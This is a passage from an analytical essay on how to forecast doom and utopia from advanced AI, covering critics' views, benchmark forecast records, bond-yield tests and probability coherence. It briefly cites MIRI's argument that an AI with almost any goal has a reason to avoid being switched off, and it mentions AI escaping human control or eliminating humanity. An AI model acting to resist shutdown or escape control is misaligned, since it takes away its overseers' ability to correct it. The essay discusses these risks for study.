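If she thinks 30% of extreme outcomes would be bad, she gives doom a probability of about 8% and utopia about 18%. She is right to consider herself a skeptic, but she would still count as someone who takes both extremes seriously.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing the two worldviews risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". The warning is fair for a single story that combines parts of both, such as one in which a superintelligence takes over AI research but takes decades to be adopted. Nadia, however, is unsure which story is true and weights each one by its probability, as the commuter did with snow.

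### Powerful AI with a middle outcome

It is also possible to expect very capable AI, even superintelligence, and still forecast something between catastrophe and paradise. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* predicts a future that remains a compromise among many parties, including individual people, for several reasons:

- Weaker AI systems will already have changed the world, and probably made it more resilient, by the time any AI can develop useful nanotechnology.
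- AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged", so there could be superhuman mathematicians and scientists that are not superhuman at anything else.
- Aligning AI may turn out to be relatively easy.
- People will find it easier to trade with AI systems than many writers suppose.
- Humanity probably won't adopt extremely ambitious goals such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea of having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and then act on it.

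Most of these reasons count against doom, and only the doubt about ambitious goals counts directly against utopia. Even then, people could enjoy lasting health and abundance without pursuing such goals. Compromise doesn't guarantee a mediocre result. If AI made the world a thousand times richer, even a small share could be lavish. A middle outcome is more likely if the parties want incompatible things, or if some of them have no bargaining power and get no share.

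The claim about uneven abilities has drawn the most direct opposition. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything people can do. He says developers could fill any gap by paying people to record themselves doing the task and adding the recordings to the next round of training, so he thinks the burden of proof has shifted to anyone who says AI cannot do a particular task.

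Narayanan accepts much of this. In an interview quoted by Kling (2026, *AI Links, 7/18/2026*), he says that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough. He thinks people will keep the work that nobody has specified, including deciding what to do next, because handing it over would expose them to "unknown unknowns". Because this is a prediction about what people will choose to delegate, evidence that AI can do the work would not refute it. Mowshowitz's argument that competition will put those who hold back at a disadvantage would count against it, since it gives a reason to expect people to delegate anyway.

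### Explaining the belief by its origins

Critics who explain the belief start instead from the intellectual history that hopeful and fearful forecasters share. Fisher and Severini give the most careful version of this explanation. They first ask whether AI will transform society, just as a forecaster needs a value for s before using b. They divide their "transformationalists" into strong ones, who consider the transformation inevitable, and weak ones, who consider it probable. Some skeptics make their own long-range forecasts and expect slower growth. Others, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu, distrust forecasts more than about ten years ahead.

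Fisher and Severini argue that these people disagree about history and philosophy more than about computers. Anyone with a view on the matter has to answer three questions, at least implicitly:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could people recognize it if it did?
- Over how long a period can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation accelerate, hold steady or stall?

On innovation, they describe a race between new ideas and "bottlenecks", the problems that hold up further progress. If ideas outpace bottlenecks, growth reinforces itself and something like the Singularity follows, but if bottlenecks accumulate faster, progress stagnates. Extrapolating from past trends to settle the question is risky. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

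Fisher and Severini conclude that belief in imminent AGI carries a heavy burden of argument, because it requires favorable answers to all three questions. The burden may be lighter than they suggest. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a machine that only imitated intelligence could qualify. A person can also forecast AGI from recent progress in AI without a theory of history. And a claim that depends on several others can still be more likely than not. Someone who gave each favorable answer an independent 80% chance would give all three together a 51% chance.

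In *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026), Mark Palko calls the dispute between people who expect abundance and people who expect extinction "essentially a sectarian disagreement". He says both groups believe that language models are about to acquire god-like powers. He traces their ideas to postwar science fiction, particularly the notion that any sufficiently complex system will spontaneously wake up with a survival instinct and an urge to dominate. Arthur C. Clarke used that notion in a 1965 short story.

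Palko criticizes the belief that AI will develop a survival instinct once it is complex enough. Some people do believe this, but it is not the best argument for doom. MIRI argues instead that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. That argument may be wrong, but pointing to an old story about a telephone network does not identify the error.

The linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. In her account, its inventors needed a label that would appeal to a funder and cover a diverse list of projects. Today the term covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces and generate text, and audiences fill in the rest from fiction. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*,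 likewise argues that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both depend on "broken metaphors".

If Bender is right, success at protein folding is poor evidence that AI will soon run companies. This is a good reason to distrust loose claims about "AI progress", but a weaker reason to reject the shared premise. Even if AI isn't one thing, a single language model that became good enough at enough kinds of work would be sufficient for the forecast transformation.

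The most political version of this case comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in a 2024 paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that include both enthusiasts for AGI and people who fear it. In Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres argue that the optimism rests less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and to a new form of eugenics. This is mainly a criticism of what these movements want and whom they would harm, so someone could accept all of it and still expect superintelligence by 2035, while fearing it more.

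### What a common origin does and doesn't prove

Ideas from fiction sometimes work. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fueled rocket, said that H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* got him interested in spaceflight. Engineers judged his rockets by whether they flew. Likewise, a critic who wants to show that belief in powerful AI is mistaken has to find a fault in the evidence or the reasoning, and the belief's origins can only suggest where to look.

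A common origin weakens the argument that the premise must be sound because even bitter opponents accept it. Agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. Suppose 20 of 100 bold claims about technology are true, and a forecaster endorses 80% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. She then endorses 16 true claims and 32 false ones, so a claim she endorses has a 33% chance of being true.

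If a second forecaster with the same record judges independently, he will endorse 80% of those 16 true claims and 40% of those 32 false ones, or 12.8 of each, so a claim they both endorse has a 50% chance of being true. If he learned his opinions from the first, he will endorse all 48, and the chance stays at 33%, even if the two disagree strongly about whether the technology will be good.

Yudkowsky, for example, kept his belief in the power of superintelligence when he turned from hope to fear, so his fear is not an independent reason to accept that belief.

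Fisher and Severini apply the same concern to surveys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and relied on polls of experts instead. Many of those experts had probably absorbed Singularitarian ideas, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. Fisher and Severini think this hid the movement's influence and made it look like neutral data. The objection has less force against the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which recruited people through their publications, though those researchers may have read the same books.

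The skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project thought doom was unlikely, but they expected powerful AI this century about as confidently as the concerned group did. The two groups had debated each other for weeks, so the skeptics' view was not fully independent. The agreement was also about what AI would be able to do, not how extreme the results would be.

A shared belief can also help make itself true. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that consider AGI inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed in it. The premise's popularity among people with billions of dollars to spend is therefore some evidence that AI will advance, even if their reasons are poor.

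### Whether skeptics have a worldview too

Anyone can attribute a view of AI to the motives, temperament or assumptions of the people who hold it. Marc Andreessen dismisses people who fear AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", such as executives who want regulations that keep out competitors. Geoffrey Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini, whose paper includes both remarks, treat skeptics in the same way, attributing their doubts to subjective beliefs about technology and history.

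The physicist Theodore Modis, perhaps the most persistent critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition always follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then leveling off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilize at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put the current American figure at about 92% and rising. Modis had presented the forecast as a rough illustration, but its error shows how hard it is to predict where growth will level off.

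The mathematics explains why. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling a quantity has used up:

growth rate = k × (1 − size ÷ ceiling)

Here k is the initial growth rate. At 1% of the ceiling, growth continues at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% of the ceiling it continues at 90%. Early data from an S-curve therefore look almost the same as endless exponential growth. Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will flatten, but the data may not settle that for years at a time, so each relies on what he already believes.

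Narayanan and Kapoor openly describe their essay as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and in their later guide they call the thesis almost tautological to people who share that worldview. Their confidence comes largely from the comparisons they choose, and history doesn't settle which comparison is right. Electricity, cars and the internet all took decades to spread, and none escaped control. But someone who compares AI with the arrival of human beings has a single precedent, which went badly for many other species.

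In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) attacks the framework from the opposite side to the doomers, whom she accuses of vastly exaggerating what AI can do. She argues that calling AI normal also relies on a story in which science and technology inevitably move toward "progress". She draws on the historian David Noble, who found corporate and military interests behind the automation of American factories. She thinks the stories of doom, abundance and normality all encourage people to accept a technology they could refuse. Her argument is a useful reminder that t depends partly on politics, though we would still have to forecast whether people will refuse AI.

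Anyone with a worldview should still make predictions. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are meaningful only within the superintelligence worldview. But the uncertainty remains even if they decline to give a number, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing disaster will act on some implicit probability. Narayanan and Kapoor do better when they name things that observers can check, such as AI's performance at geopolitical forecasting.

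They also say the test of their view is whether a leap in capability quickly changes how people live and work. Because they expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI, a disappointing new model is no reason to adopt their view, and a breakthrough tomorrow would be no reason to abandon it. They argue that AI's effects on society are harder to foresee than progress in the technology itself, and they give Kokotajlo's record as an example. In 2021 he published predictions of how AI would develop up to 2026. By their account, he was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded.

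## What the evidence says about the shared premise

Kokotajlo's mixed record is fairly typical. Most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025, while those who expected little effect on growth and employment by late 2026 have been right so far. The evidence for imminence is now strong, which is a good reason to raise t, but the evidence about magnitude is much weaker, so e remains almost as uncertain as before.

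### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about the path to AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, though not by much. What they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

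| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
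| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The task lengths in the third row are how long a skilled person would need. Todd made the first two forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and he was more bullish than most other members.

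The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these, on the equations that describe moving fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. That gap has closed in mathematics, so people who doubt that AGI is near can no longer point to it there.

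### How far these misses should move anyone

Suppose Priya thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is on a fast trend and a 70% chance that it is on a slow one. She gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 on the fast trend and a 20% chance on the slow one, which makes 35% overall. She then learns that AI has reached a milestone years early. She would have given that an 80% chance on the fast trend and a 10% chance on the slow one, so the fast trend now has a probability of:

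(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

Her overall chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 35% to 59%.

She should not repeat this calculation for every row of the table. The same few models account for the high scores in mathematics and programming and for the revenue, so a single faster trend could explain all the misses. If she treated a second early milestone as independent evidence, she would put the probability of the fast trend at 96%, which is far too confident.

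Forecasters can also correct for underestimating progress. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the faster and slower trends. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this, and his forecasts became more accurate. His median revenue forecast, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may even have been too high. The record supports trusting the recent trend, but it does not show that progress will keep beating expectations.

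It also cannot settle what happens after the trend reaches some threshold. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, which Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write. They later raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would finish around the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and research staff to cause further delay, not counting any help from AI in doing the research.

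This arithmetic assumes that the later steps of the scenario will happen. AI's progress through 2025 and 2026 is evidence that it may soon automate programming. It is much weaker evidence that an AI that can do this would become superintelligent within a year or two, because that depends on how much research speeds up when AI does more of it.

The same limit applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between skeptics and people concerned about AI risk, published in 2024. Superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptical group, have since been among the forecasters predicting the slowest AI progress, so the skeptics' timelines deserve less trust than they did. But their main doubt was whether powerful AI would displace humans within decades or centuries, which a mathematics score cannot resolve.

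### Where timeline forecasts stand

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review of AGI forecasts for the research organization RAND. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review found that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates. As of early 2026, the central estimates from the markets and models were in the 2030s, well before the 2047 estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

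Sarma and colleagues think the shift is more credible because independent methods agree on it. The methods are less independent than they look, though, since survey respondents, traders and modelers all watch the same products improve. The review also describes serious weaknesses:

- No long-range AGI forecast has come due, so nobody can check which forecasters are reliable.
- AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and some have already seen the test questions in their training data.
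- People who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

Different definitions explain only some of the spread. The evidence makes it reasonable to expect AGI by 2040, but it doesn't justify much confidence in any particular year.

### Small effects on the economy so far

Forecasters did much better on the economy than on AI itself. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that none has appeared. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* reports savings at individual firms, in work such as software development and call centers, but limited evidence of faster productivity growth in most studies of the whole economy.

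One reason is that people use AI widely but not yet for much of their work. The economist Mohamed El-Erian, who describes AI's spread as broad but shallow, argues in *AI's market path will get bumpier* (2026) that much of the potential productivity gain remains untapped because AI is not deeply embedded in how firms work. If AI cut the time needed for the tasks covered by the table's 5.7% figure by 30%, it would save 1.7% of all working time, which is about as much as the American economy grows in an ordinary year.

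Small effects in 2026 are weak evidence against a high e, because both sides expected them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption over decades. People who expect explosive growth mostly think it will come once AI can do nearly all of a job, since until then the remaining human tasks limit output.

Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says the critical question is whether AI will bring a one-time increase in what the economy can produce or a lasting increase in its growth rate. The gap between these outcomes becomes enormous over time, as these illustrative paths show.

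| Path | Size of the economy after 20 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2% growth a year | 1.5 |
| 2% growth a year, plus a one-time gain of 15% | 1.7 |
| 5% growth a year | 2.7 |
| 30% growth a year | 190 |

The second path would be a great success for an ordinary technology and would clearly count as a middle outcome. Only the last path resembles the growth that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expect from aligned AI. A short boom would be poor evidence of permanently faster growth, because a one-time gain could look the same at first. If the 15% gain arrived over five years, the economy would grow by almost 5% a year during that time, as it would on the third path.

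So far, the clearest economic effects of AI come from building it rather than using it. Liberty Street Economics reports that demand from AI companies has raised prices, including those of memory chips. This spending shows that the companies expect large profits, but it cannot show that they are right, or that the rest of the economy will be transformed if they are.

### The interest-rate test

Chow and colleagues proposed using real interest rates to test the shared premise, because investors have to take a view on the distant future when they buy long-term bonds. The prospect of either rapid growth or extinction discourages saving and so raises real rates. The test therefore doesn't require deciding first whether AI will turn out well.

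Their benchmark uses the Ramsey rule from earlier, with impatience at 1% and θ at 1. If consumption grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate is 2%, close to what rich countries have had in recent years. If AI raises growth to 30%, the rate is 31%, which would be unprecedented.

In the forum post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

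Rates have since risen. Inflation-linked bonds with almost ten years to run sold at a real yield of 1.84% in November 2025, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2025). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) puts the 10-year real yield at 2.91% by December 2, 2026. Thirty-year rates rose too. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026) lists 2.47% for a February sale, and the market rate was around 3% in August, near an 18-year high.

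The 30-year rate was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, when Halperin discussed it in an interview, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called it the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms, and far below what it would be if investors shared San Francisco's expectations. He thought expectations of 30% growth would push rates up dramatically, but expectations of 5% growth would be hard to detect. He also considers a rapid acceleration quite possible in the longer run, if AI comes close to automating all human labor.

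### How much probability could current rates conceal?

A simple model gives a rough answer. A bond's payment is useless if everyone is dead, and also if AI has made everything so plentiful that money no longer matters. Let s be the chance that one of these happens within 30 years. Investors will then pay only (1 − s) times as much for a 30-year bond as they otherwise would. If the real rate would have been 2% with no such prospect, it becomes:

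r = 1.02 ÷ (1 − s)^(1/30) − 1

| Chance of doom or utopia within 30 years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% (Omar) | 2.2% |
| 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 72% (Ruth) | 6.4% |
| 90% | 10.1% |

If every investor agreed with Ruth, the rate would be more than twice what it was in August. The test is therefore good evidence that investors as a group do not think an extreme outcome is almost certain.

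Bond market interest rates are much less informative about moderate credences. In this model, a rate of 3% fits a 25% chance of an extreme outcome, but it also fits no chance at all if the rate would have been 3% anyway. The rate is therefore consistent with giving doom 10% and utopia 15%.

The recent rise in bond yields also has ordinary explanations. Chinn (2026) shows in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in 10-year yields after February came from real rates, so fear of inflation was not the main cause. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that investors point mainly to heavy borrowing. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, already double the total for 2025, and the US government was heading for a deficit of $1.9 trillion. Relatively strong growth and expected increases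 in central bank rates also contributed.

Belief in AI partly explains why companies are borrowing so much to build data centers, since they would not do so if they expected the buildings to go unused. But a company can earn a good return on a data center even if AI is only as important as the internet.

### When hope or fear might not raise rates

The link between AI and interest rates is also less certain than the basic argument suggests. Chow and colleagues explain that people save more when they are unsure how much they will have later. With V for the variance of consumption growth, the Ramsey rule becomes:

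r = ρ + δ + θ × g − ½ × θ² × V

AI could both raise expected growth and make it less predictable, and these effects would at least partly offset each other. The uncertainty would have to be very large to outweigh the higher expected growth. If θ is 1 and AI adds two percentage points to expected growth, the standard deviation of yearly growth would have to reach about 20 percentage points to cancel the effect of that increase.

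Inequality might matter more. In work excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the economist Caleb Maresca models an economy in which people own different assets. In the model, growth jumps from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Owners of AI companies become much richer, while people who hold safe bonds may expect to have less to spend and so want to save more. If Maresca is right, low interest rates are compatible with a widespread belief in transformative AI.

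Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a further objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues discuss two cases where the kind of growth matters. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, getting richer along with everyone else gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps creating new things worth buying, extra money stays valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects a treatment in 2045 that adds 30 healthy years to life might save more now to afford it.

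In both cases, hope for utopia would leave interest rates roughly where they are, but fear of extinction would still raise them. The test would then detect only fear of extinction and lose its main advantage, which is that it works for either outcome.

### Bond yields when new models come out

Another approach is to see how bond yields move after news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. On the basic argument, news of faster progress should have raised them.

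Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from disappointments by checking whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their expected date for AGI earlier or later around each release. The date moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 that suggested faster progress. The pattern held up in several checks, including comparisons with thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates. It was weaker over longer periods, and removing two or three releases could make it statistically insignificant.

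Taken at face value, the result means that good news about AI made investors expect less growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. In a standard model, the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty such releases would lower it by almost three points, so investors would have had to start out extremely worried or extremely hopeful. It is hard to believe that they did, or that each impressive new model made them think an extreme outcome was less likely.

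Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that extreme outcomes cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in the probability of extinction should move both prices in the same proportion. But the prices of the two kinds of long-term bonds moved by different proportions.

The alternative explanations include Maresca's argument about inequality, extra saving by wealthy households that gain from AI, and the possibility that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi cannot tell which is correct. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but a technology could shift bond yields by a tenth of a percentage point without being transformative. A safer conclusion is that if good news about AI can lower yields, the low yields used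 in the interest-rate test are weaker evidence that investors expect little from AI.

### What would change people's minds

Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make people revise their expectations. For example, it would count against long timelines if AI completed several-week software projects without help or automated more than half of AI research.

The first could come fairly soon. The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time reached three hours in April 2026, and Todd thinks it is on track for about six by the end of the year, which would be a doubling in eight months. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, which would take almost four more doublings to reach. At the same pace, AI would get there in mid-2029, though it could finish some projects of that length earlier. If the figure stayed near six hours until 2029 despite heavy spending on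 computing power, people who expect AGI this decade should push their dates back.

Neither event would do much to persuade someone who accepts that AGI is near but doubts that it will change everything. Better evidence for that person would come from industries where AI has taken over most of the work. If their output grew several times faster than before and other industries followed, the case for a high e would be much stronger. If firms everywhere came to rely on AI and growth still settled back to 2% after a few good years, utopia would look much less realistic. The case for doom would weaken less, because an AI system could escape human control without first making anyone richer.

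Interest rates would be stronger evidence if they rose without another obvious cause. In the simple model above, Ruth's beliefs imply a 30-year real rate of 6.4%. If rates reached that level in many countries while governments and companies were borrowing no more than usual, skeptics would need another reason why so few people wanted to save.

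## Whether the two credences add up

Checking whether someone's credences in doom and utopia are consistent requires only the exact wording of the two forecasts and some arithmetic. It doesn't require evidence about what AI will do, such as bond yields or benchmark scores.

### A test for any pair of numbers

Before adding a person's P(doom) to their P(utopia), a reader should check four things:

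- Both forecasts run to the same date.
- Both assume the same conditions, such as that someone builds superintelligence or that governments don't pause AI development.
- The two outcomes can't both happen.
- The forecaster accepts the probability left over for middle outcomes.

Suppose a forecaster gives doom a 70% chance if anyone builds superintelligence, and gives utopia a 40% chance by 2100. These figures are compatible even though they total 110%, because only the first assumes that superintelligence exists. If she thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving in time to cause doom by 2100, her overall chance of doom by then is about 35%. The total falls to 75%, which leaves 25% for middle outcomes.

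A contradiction can also go unnoticed when the two forecasts have different end dates. Suppose someone gives a 45% chance of doom by 2050 and a 50% chance of utopia by 2100. These add up to 95%, but if the same person sees a further 20% chance of doom between 2050 and 2100, the total for 2100 is 115%.

The last check is useful because people often haven't thought about the remainder. Someone who says "20% doom, 30% utopia" has given half of their probability to futures in between. If that surprises them, they should change one of the numbers.

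### Why the total can't exceed 100%

Suppose Hugo gives doom a 50% chance and utopia a 70% chance, with the same date and conditions for both. Philosophers often explain what is wrong with such numbers with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers fair one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Given his credences, Hugo should consider $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, and $70 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if utopia happens. He buys both for $120.

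| What happens | The tickets pay | Hugo's result |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | $100 | −$20 |
| Utopia | $100 | −$20 |
| Middle outcome | $0 | −$120 |

Credences that add up to less than 100% across all the possibilities cause the opposite problem. If Hugo gave doom 20%, utopia 30% and a middle outcome 30%, he would think it fair to sell tickets on all three for a total of $80. He would then owe $100 whatever happened.

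Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, of course, and money might be worthless in a utopia. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti found a version of the argument that needs no payouts. It gives each forecast a penalty. For every possible outcome, take the difference between the credence and the truth (1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others), square it, and add up the results. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a smaller penalty in every possible case. If Hugo gives a middle outcome no chance, he would do better to move to 40% for doom and 60% for utopia:

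| What happens | Penalty for 50% and 70% | Penalty for 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Utopia | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Middle outcome | 1.74 | 1.52 |

Hugo's new numbers are coherent, but they leave no probability for a middle outcome. Because the total is t × e, it can't be larger than either factor. Someone whose credences in doom and utopia total 95% must be at least 95% sure that transformative AI will arrive by the deadline, and at least 95% sure that the result will be extreme if it does. That leaves at most 5% for all delays, bans, partial successes and slow rollouts combined. This could be the right forecast, but defending it takes a reason to dismiss each of those possibilities, and an argument that AI is dangerous or wonderful isn't such a reason.

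### Scott Alexander's numbers

Few people publish enough figures for anyone to apply the test. Scott Alexander did so in *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Several of his forecasts concern a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives:

- a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity
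- an "additional 30% chance", if they don't eliminate humanity, that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence
- a 40% chance that the world in 2100 looks like utopia to its inhabitants, which includes a 20% chance that it would also look like utopia to us

The most natural reading treats the 30% as a conditional probability. It then applies to the 80% of cases in which the AIs don't want to eliminate humanity, and adds 24%:

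0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

This 44% is a broad version of doom, since it includes disasters that AI might not cause. Alexander himself uses "p(doom)" for a figure of about 20%. If none of the curtailed futures look like utopia, doom and utopia total 84%, which leaves 16% for middle outcomes. Other readings give different remainders:

| Reading | Doom | Utopia | Overlap | Middle outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
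| Conditional 30%, no overlap | 44% | 40% | 0% | 16% |
| "Additional 30%" means 30 percentage points | 50% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| Utopia has to look like one to us too | 44% | 20% | 0% | 36% |
| Futures that seem utopian only to their inhabitants are all curtailed | 44% | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Only elimination counts as doom | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

On any reading, his two probabilities add up to at most 90%, so they are consistent. The remaining 10% or more is left for something in between, so he is not predicting that the future must be either catastrophe or utopia.

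The two outcomes could overlap. Alexander thinks things would probably go fine even in most cases where someone used AI to seize power, because a completely secure dictator in a world of plenty would have no reason for brutality except sadism. He also describes a world that seems utopian only to the people in it, where effective "breads-and-circuses" keep everyone happy at the cost of important parts of human life. A permanent dictatorship of that kind could count as both curtailed and utopian. But his main argument for utopia assumes there is no permanent dictatorship, so he probably didn't intend much overlap.

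Dates cause more trouble, because only the utopia estimate has one. Alexander puts a 25% chance on AGI arriving after 2045, and a 25% chance on the point of no return coming more than 50 years after AGI. The point of no return could therefore come after 2100, and a world that looked like utopia in 2100 could still end in disaster later. If the point of no return has a 75% chance of coming by 2100, and its timing doesn't affect the outcome, the chance of broad doom by 2100 is about 33%, which leaves 27% for middle outcomes instead of 16%.

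The 2100 date also limits how likely utopia can be. Suppose that utopia requires AI powerful enough to pass the point of no return, and that no curtailed future counts as utopian. Only 56% of the futures that pass the point avoid broad doom, so a 40% chance of utopia by 2100 requires at least a 71% chance of passing the point by then (0.40 ÷ 0.56). Even at 71%, every future that passed the point by 2100 and avoided doom would have to be a utopia. Alexander's timelines are compatible with a 71% chance but don't guarantee it. He gives a 75% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 75% chance of a gap of less than 50 years between AGI and the point of no return. If these are independent, there is a 56% chance of both, which would put the point before 2095. Later AGI with a short gap, or earlier AGI with a long one, would add to that, but his figures aren't enough to calculate by how much.

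His forecasts also differ in their conditions. The timelines assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research, but the 30% includes nuclear war, and he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before the point of no return. He had settled on a P(doom) of 20% before he considered a pause realistic. If a pause removed the danger completely, a 40% chance of one should lower that figure to 12% (60% of 20%). He rejects that reduction partly because a pause mostly delays the danger, and delay doesn't lower a P(doom) that has no deadline.

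Alexander thinks his real P(doom) is a few points above 20% without a pause, and a few points below it once he allows for the possibility of one. He rounds both to 20%. Suppose the true figures are 22% and 18%. The law of total probability then gives his chance of doom if a pause does happen:

(0.18 − 0.60 × 0.22) ÷ 0.40 = 0.12

Alexander thinks pauses are more likely in worlds that are safer anyway, for example because AI arrives later and people get more warning, so the drop from 22% to 12% would not mean that a pause cuts the risk by ten points. Alexander (2026) illustrates the general problem in a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If the Democrats win an election because the economy is already bad, and it stays bad for another year, then "If the Democrats win, the economy is likely to be bad" would be a correct forecast even if their victory did no harm. He calls for separate causal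 forecasts, which estimate what changing one thing would do while everything else stayed the same. Without them, a person's credences can be coherent and still mislead anyone who reads a conditional forecast as advice.

In June, Alexander invited readers to fill in their own numbers and promised to report the results within a few weeks. He does not appear to have published them by early December 2026. If the same people answered all his questions, their answers would show how many of them give substantial weight to both extremes.

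### Survival is not utopia

It is tempting to read a P(doom) of 6% as a 94% chance that things go well. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, set out a method that shows why this is a mistake, although they use it only to estimate the chance of destruction. They describe four ways that humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
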